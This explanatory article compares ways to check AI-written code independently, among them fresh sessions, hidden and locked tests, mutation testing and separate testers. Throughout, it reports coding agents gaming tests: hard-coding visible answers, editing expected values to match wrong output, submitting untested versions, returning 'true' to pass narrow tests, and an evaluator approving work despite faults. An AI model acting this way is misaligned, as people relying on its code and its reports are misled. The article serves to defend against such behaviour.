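*Who Verifies the Builder?* compared a builder's own tests with tests from a fresh session of the same model, using three small services for payments, room bookings and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its tests five times. A fresh session then wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the code. On versions with 46 planted faults, the builder's tests caught about 85 percent and the fresh session's about 95 percent. The fresh session's tests did better on 11 faults,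 the builder's did better on one, and they tied on 34.

All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so it had not misread anything, but it had left some of their behaviour untested. For example, the payment service must recognise a repeated payment even if the user has logged in again in the meantime. The builder handled such cases correctly, but its tests missed two planted faults of this kind in all ten trials, while the fresh session's tests caught them in six. The extra tests would therefore have protected the services against later changes, but the programs had no faults to fix at the time.

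The fresh session used a median of 126,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per service, and its tests raised false alarms. At first, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of the false alarms came from the researchers' test runner, which failed any test written in one common format. With the runner fixed, the tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs, so someone has to judge disputes between the tester and the builder.

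*SpecGuardBench* (2026) found similar problems in checks that four coding agents built from written specifications. None of the agents produced faithful checks on more than 63 percent of the 291 tasks. The false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. Most of the violations that the checks missed went undetected even with inputs proven to expose them, so these agents had more trouble judging results than choosing inputs.

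A fresh session removes the influence of the code, but the model may still misread the delivery rule.

### Acceptance tests that the agent cannot read

A team can also split its tests into two sets. The agent works with one and never sees the other, which the team stores outside the project and runs at the end. This guards against a program that passes the visible tests but doesn't do the task correctly, whether the mismatch is deliberate or accidental.

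*SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between models' results on visible and hidden tests. In its database task, the visible tests checked individual features, such as selecting, joining and grouping records, and the hidden tests combined them. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gap grew as the tasks became more complex. Part of the gap is probably due to the hidden tests being harder.

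In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In one of these runs, the coding agent had written the answers to its two visible cases into the program. Across the whole task, however, most runs on hidden cases failed because the program crashed or ran out of time, a more basic problem than overfitting.

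The gap was smaller in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026). Depending on the method, between 5.6 and 18.8 percent of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. In one group, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, but five failed the hidden tests. The agent had revised none of the programs because it had no failures to respond to, so more rounds of revision would not have helped.

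Hidden tests also have to check the software that was requested. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that were asked for a reusable library and had tests to work against. The agents put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

Hidden tests become less secret as they are used. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) hides 30 to 60 percent of its tests, but in production it shows the agent any hidden test that fails, so the team then needs a new hidden test for the same behaviour. *Who Verifies the Builder?* reveals less, telling the builder which input failed and which rule was broken, but not what the test contains.

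The independence of a hidden test depends on who wrote it. If the agent that misread the delivery rule also wrote the hidden tests, they will repeat the mistake and check that delivery is free at 50 euros.

### Fuzzing, static analysis and other programs

Changing the testing method helps with cases nobody thought to test. Fuzzing with generated inputs, as in the Bun project, is easy to repeat, but by itself it detects only crashes and similar obvious failures.

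Property-based testing adds a general rule that every result must obey. For the shop, the rule might be that a larger order never costs more to deliver. The developer's faulty function obeys this rule at every total, so the test would miss the fault. Properties can also be wrong. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, two of the 15 sets of property tests rejected a correct converter of Roman numerals because they required an error for "IIII", a numeral the specification allowed.

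Static analysis examines code without running it and reports patterns such as a variable that never receives a value. It applies the same fixed rules no matter who wrote the code, so the author's misreading of a requirement can't influence it. But it has no information about the requirements, such as what delivery should cost. In Szych and Schwerk's study, an automatic quality tool gave faulty programs its top grade.

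Software from outside the project provides a stronger check where it exists. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reports on large agent-written programs, including a version of make, a tool that builds other software from source code. This version passed all the agents' tests but could at first build little more than a simple C program. Some of the tests had checked only that it accepted an option, not that the option had any effect. Trying to build real software exposed the missing features, and fixing the problems took about another week.

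Agents' own tests may be particularly prone to such gaps. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents add mocks more often than other contributors. A mock is a stand-in for another part of the system, and a test that uses one can pass even if the real parts don't work together.

When two programs disagree, either may be wrong. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), agents rebuilt old software from its documentation. Three models' programs produced identical logs in which an event came one step earlier than the checker expected, but the checker contradicted the specification's own example. In a simulation task from the same project, a 134-line program earned full marks without simulating anything, by evaluating formulas printed in the specification.

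### Formal proof and the statement that it proves

A formal proof shows by logic that a program satisfies a precise statement for every possible input. For the delivery function, the statement could be:

- if total > 50, the fee is 0
- if total ≤ 50, the fee is 5

A proof tool would reject the developer's function and could return 50 as a counterexample without anyone having to think of testing it. Persuasive comments in the code would not affect the result.

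But someone has to turn the shop's two sentences into that statement. A developer who reads "over 50 euros" as "50 euros or more" will write `total >= 50` there as well. The tool will then produce a valid proof that the faulty function satisfies the statement for every order. A statement can also be true but too weak. If it requires only that the fee is never negative, a function that always returns 0 satisfies it.

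*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) applies the method to AI-written security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The agent writes the code and the statements, and a separate tool checks the proof. The project also uses published test values, timing measurements, and trials in which the software exchanges messages with established programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH. Only these trials check how the protocols behave with software that other people wrote, and they could expose a statement that describes a protocol incorrectly.

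The program that the tool examined may also differ from the one that users will run. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which applies proof to 500 real software issues, addresses this by requiring that the patch pass hidden tests, that the proof succeed, and that at least two of three auditors agree that the proved program corresponds to the patch.

AI can do much of the work of proving code correct, but a person who knows what the customer wants still has to read the statement being proved. Reading it is a good use of a reviewer's time when it is much shorter than the code. For a whole online shop, with its layout, suppliers and refunds, writing a complete statement could take longer than building the shop.

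### A different model as tester

Using another company's model is easy, though it means paying a second provider, and it can remove mistakes specific to the first model. The results are mixed, with cross-model review helping mainly when the reviewing model was better at programming than the one it reviewed.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* found no gain from replacing the fresh Claude session with GPT-5.5 as verifier. Detection fell to about 85 percent, the same as with the builder's own tests. The Claude verifier did better on 13 faults, and GPT-5.5 did better on none. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply be the weaker tester.

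A model's skill at programming is a poor predictor of its skill at testing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) had 15 models write engineering programs and, separately, tests for such programs. A test counted as good if it accepted a correct program and rejected all the faulty ones assigned to it.

| Model | Correct programs (%) | Good tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1 | 49.9 |
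| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 74.3 |

The model that was best at programming wrote good tests only half the time, and Luna, a model that was mediocre at programming, was one of the three best at testing. A team that wants a second model for testing should therefore try several on faults from its own work.

Giving the checker new information may help more than switching to a different model. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out that a checker with an independent source of information adds different evidence even if it is the same model. For example, a second session of the same model might settle the 50-euro question if it can read the shop's old invoices, while a different model given only the same two sentences can only interpret them again.

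### Acceptance criteria from another person

Somebody who did not learn the rule from the developer has to say what the program should do in order to catch a misreading. The shop's owner could write five examples before coding begins, including "an order of exactly 50.00 euros pays 5 euros". The developer or the agent then turns the examples into tests without changing the expected results.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates what a reviewer misses without such criteria. Claude found all five faults of well-known kinds in every review. Its detection rate for faults that broke a specialised convention ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how much knowledge of the field they required. One function estimated values between known rates by the wrong method. Claude missed this in all five reviews, criticised the sorting of the data instead, and declared the function correct.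 Scenarios written in advance caught the faults, but their author had designed them to catch those faults, so this is weak evidence about scenarios in general.

Working out what the criteria should be takes longer than writing them down. Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks needed only about five rules each, and a model could draft most of them from the request, but the few it left out were the ones that caught the faults. A colleague who reviews an AI-drafted list therefore has to look for missing rules, which is harder than checking the listed ones.

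An AI tester can help by asking questions. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, testers that worked from the specification raised at least one open question in 91 percent of runs, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. But no tester asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which someone who runs such a service might well think to ask.

A second person can still misread the requirement in the same way, or the customer may have asked for the wrong thing. Concrete examples reduce that risk because an owner who skims past "over 50 euros" has to decide whether the fee is right when they see it listed beside 50.00.

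### Locked tests and somebody else's approval

An agent that can edit its tests can make any program pass. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted after checking their own work. In 30 cases, AI judges found that the agent had changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy. Kimi K3, for instance, replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In another 15 cases, the agent changed the program after its last test and submitted the untested version.

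A team can prevent much of an agent's cheating on tests by giving it read-only access to them and having a separate server run the original tests on the exact version to be released. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared kinds of access using tests altered to contradict the task. An agent could pass these tests only by cheating, which GPT-5 did in 54 percent of one set of tasks from real projects.

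| Access to the tests | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | Normal results |
| Read only | Stops edits, but not special cases in the program | Close to normal |
| None | Almost none | Worse results |

Hiding tests made honest work worse, presumably because agents use tests to learn what the program should do. A team can get some of the benefits of both showing and hiding tests by letting the agent read only some of them.

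Letting agents object by stopping and asking for a person also reduced cheating. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These rates are out of date because the models are from 2025. Agents still need a way to object, since a locked test may be wrong.

Having someone other than the author decide when to release keeps the author's wish to finish from influencing the decision. That person needs more information than passing test results. *Who Verifies the Builder?* proposes a report that lists the evidence for each requirement and what nobody checked, but it did not test whether such reports improve decisions. Separate approval also delays the release, and an approver who misreads a requirement the same way the author did will approve the resulting fault.

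### Mutation testing and its use at Meta

Mutation testing measures whether tests would detect a fault. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` turned into `>=`. The tool runs the tests on each mutant and counts it as killed if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding equivalent mutants, which no test could detect because they behave exactly like the original.

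Suppose a correct delivery fee function checks whether `total > 50`. Tests at 30 and 80 euros reach 100 percent coverage, but a mutant that uses `>=` survives because it returns the same fees for both totals. A test that expects a 5 euro fee at 50 euros kills it. The mutation score can therefore show that a test is missing even when coverage is complete.

But the mutation score is calculated as if the current program were correct. The developer's version has `>=`, and its test expects 0 at 50 euros. If the tool changes `>=` to `>`, that test fails and the mutant counts as killed, which raises the score even though the test checks for the faulty result.

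In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) used mutants to generate tests as well as to judge them. A language model used descriptions of earlier privacy faults to plant similar ones in 10,795 classes (units of code) from apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. It discarded mutants that seemed equivalent to the original code, then wrote tests that passed on the original and failed on the mutant. Of the 571 new tests this produced, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded them. In trials, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed and judged 36 percent relevant to privacy.

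Acceptance does not show that a test caught a real fault. The tests had to pass on the existing code, so they could only catch faults introduced by later changes. The same model, Llama 3.1, planted the faults and wrote the tests, so if it never generated a certain kind of fault, the tests would not target that kind either.

A later system at Meta looks for faults in new changes before release. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it works:

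1. A risk model selects the changes most likely to cause serious failures.
2. A language model infers what the programmer meant to do and lists what could go wrong.
3. It plants those faults in the old version and writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the mutants.
4. The system runs the tests on the new version. A failure shows that the behaviour has changed, perhaps by mistake.

Most such failures are false alarms, because programmers usually change behaviour on purpose. After AI judges, fixed rules and people had filtered the failures, the team asked 41 engineers whether a particular change was intended. Eight changes were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took an engineer a few minutes at most. The results do not show how many faults the system missed. The team also put the question to the author of the change, and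 an author who had misread the requirement would say yes.

### Measuring overlap with planted faults

A team can also use planted faults to measure how far two checks are independent:

1. Take a program whose correct behaviour somebody has established.
2. Plant faults one at a time. Include misread rules and omissions from the team's own history as well as small slips.
3. Run both checks on every version without letting one see the other's findings.
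4. Run both on the correct program too, and count the false alarms.
5. List which faults each check missed, and compare the lists.

Suppose there are 100 faults, of which the first check misses 40 and the second misses 30. If the checks are independent, the second should miss 30 percent of the 40 faults that the first missed, which is 12, and catch the other 28. If the second check instead misses 28 of those 40, it catches only 12 that the first missed, although it still catches 70 of the 100 faults overall.

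| Faults that both miss | Catches that the second check adds | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | The checks complement each other perfectly |
| 12 | 28 | Independent |
| 28 | 12 | Strong overlap |
| 30 | 10 | The second check misses nothing that the first one catches |

With 100 faults, independent checks would usually have between 8 and 16 shared misses by chance, so 28 is clear evidence of overlap. With ten faults, they would average 1.2 shared misses, so a result of 0 or 2 would be very little evidence either way.

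The same calculation can be applied to published data. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the fresh session wrote one set of tests from the specification and a later set with the code in view. Each set was run five times against each of the 46 faults, for 230 trials. Both sets caught the fault in 186 trials, only the specification tests in 27, and only the later tests in 7. Both missed it in the remaining 10. The specification tests missed 17 trials in total and the later tests 37, so if their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss about 3 (17 × 37 ÷ 230). Half of the 10 shared misses came from a single fault that both sets missed in all five trials. The two sets were not fully independent, since the model could see the earlier tests when it wrote the later ones.

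Repeating the same check gives the most overlap in which faults are caught and missed. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) ran test-writing agents several times on 90 real faults. For 59 of them, about two-thirds, an ordinary agent either caught the fault in every run or missed it in every run, so another run would have changed nothing. An agent that worked from written specifications found 12 faults that the ordinary one missed, and missed 3 that the ordinary one found.

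The result depends on which faults the team plants. Two AI checks may appear independent when the faults are swapped signs and missing lines, but fail together on every ambiguous rule. If the person who establishes the correct behaviour has misread the specification, checks that share the misreading will score better than they should.

### Agent designs with a separate tester

Several designs from 2026 combine these measures. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* added a tester after finding that in 71 of its 249 wrong programs, the agent's checks shared an error or untested assumption with the program. The tester has the task description and a compiled copy of the program, which it can run but not read. It keeps its tests from one version to the next, sends written comments to the coder, and alone decides when to submit.

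The researchers tried two models in both roles, five times on each of 17 tasks. For comparison, each model also wrote a single answer without running any code.

| Arrangement | Correct programs, out of 85 | Chance that three attempts all succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, single answer | 70 | 68.8 |
| Astra writes, Claude Fable 5.1 tests | 79 | 88.8 |
| Fable alone, single answer | 74 | 79.4 |
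| Fable writes, Astra tests | 75 | 84.7 |

Astra improved considerably with a tester, while Fable produced only one more correct program. Neither result isolates the effect of separation, because the pairs could also run and revise their programs. Running and revising can help a lot on their own, as when DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 33 to 66 percent correct without a separate tester. The researchers call their result exploratory and recommend comparing the pairs with single agents on the same budget.

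An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which a planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. A single agent, asked for a tool for making video games, produced one whose games did not respond to the controls. The three-part system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the evaluator may not account for all of the improvement because the planner also gave the generator a much fuller specification.

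The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. At first it found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway. The evaluator and generator also agreed in advance on what would count as finished, which keeps the work focused but gives both the same reading of the task. With a newer model, the engineer found the evaluator "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the generator already did reliably, but the evaluator still caught missing features on harder ones.

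The security company StrongDM goes furthest in removing people from software development. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there in which nobody writes or reviews code by hand. After agents began to pass narrow tests by returning "true", the team wrote scenarios of what users do and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges how many of the runs would satisfy a user. The team also had agents build imitations of services such as Slack and Jira so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

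Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, but doubts the economics. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month. McCarthy gives no fault counts, so it is hard to tell whether the scenarios catch what a human reviewer would catch. Agents also built the imitation services, and an agent that misunderstood how Slack behaves could build the same mistake into both the imitation and the product.

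Extra testing does not always help. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tests from the builder and from the fresh session caught the same 14 of 15 faults in the equipment-loan service every time. Chen and colleagues told agents to write more tests or none, and found no significant change in the number of issues solved.

### Matching the separation to the harm

An extra check is worth having if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. That harm depends on how bad a failure would be and how often the check finds something that every other check missed. If 20 orders a month come to exactly 50 euros, the delivery fault costs the shop 100 euros a month. Five examples from the owner would recover their cost almost at once, but a separate test team would always cost more than it saved.

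*Who Verifies the Builder?* recommends requiring stronger evidence where the risk is higher. Tests for rules about who may read a document should kill every mutant of the access checks, while a few examples are enough for a function that formats text. Becker and colleagues' system at Meta likewise focuses on changes that a risk model flags.

No experiment has established where the thresholds should lie, so the following scale is a matter of judgement.

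| What a failure could do | Example | Reasonable separation |
|---|---|---|
| Waste its author's time | A script that sorts holiday photos | Tests from a fresh session |
| Cost some money, with a remedy at hand | The delivery function | Also, examples from the owner before coding, and tests that the agent cannot edit |
| Do lasting damage, or damage that nobody notices | Payments, medical records, access rights | Also, hidden acceptance tests by another person, fuzzing, mutation testing, and somebody else's approval for release |
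| Injure or kill | The rudder limit | Everything that the safety standard requires, proof of the critical parts where feasible, and a measurement of what the checks miss together |

How easily a company can undo a failure matters as much as how large the failure is. A company can refund a wrong fee, but it can't make a leaked address private again. CrowdStrike's faulty update was hard to undo because it disabled the computers that needed the correction.

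The scale applies to parts of a program rather than to whole companies. A small shop can release a new banner after a glance at the screen, but have a second person write the expected results for refunds and for access to customers' addresses.
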